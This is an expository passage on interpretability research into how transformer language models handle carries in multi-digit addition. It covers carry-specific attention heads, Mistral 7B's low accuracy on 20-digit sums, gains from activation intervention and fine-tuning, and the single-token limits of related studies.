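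Longer numbers bring back the problem of carries. *How do autoregressive transformers solve full addition?* (Peixu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that a few attention heads in the middle layers control the carry, and that different heads handle carries of different lengths. Because none of these heads takes in the whole number, the models struggle with long sums. Mistral 7B, for instance, got only 2% of 20-digit additions right. Intervening on its activations, without retraining, raised accuracy to 38%.

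Separate heads for separate carry lengths resemble the special cases that Charton and Narayanan found in networks trained on the Collatz problem. Such a method looks better on short numbers than on long ones. A carry has to pass through a column that adds up to 9 in only 4.5% of random two-digit sums, but this happens at least once in about 60% of random 20-digit sums. A model that handles only the shortest carries would therefore fail on most 20-digit sums.

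The intervention changed no weights, which shows that part of the ability was already in Mistral 7B. Even with the intervention, the model got 62% of the sums wrong. Fine-tuning produced a new mechanism for the harder cases, but according to Peixu and colleagues, the model still had trouble with sums longer than those in its training data.

Nobody has yet connected these carry heads to the neurons that respond to ranges and remainders. Nikankin and colleagues, Feucht and colleagues, and Naganna and colleagues all studied answers that fit into a single token, so their models never had to pass a carry from one token to the next. Nikankin and colleagues note that their conclusions might not hold for models that read numbers one digit at a time.
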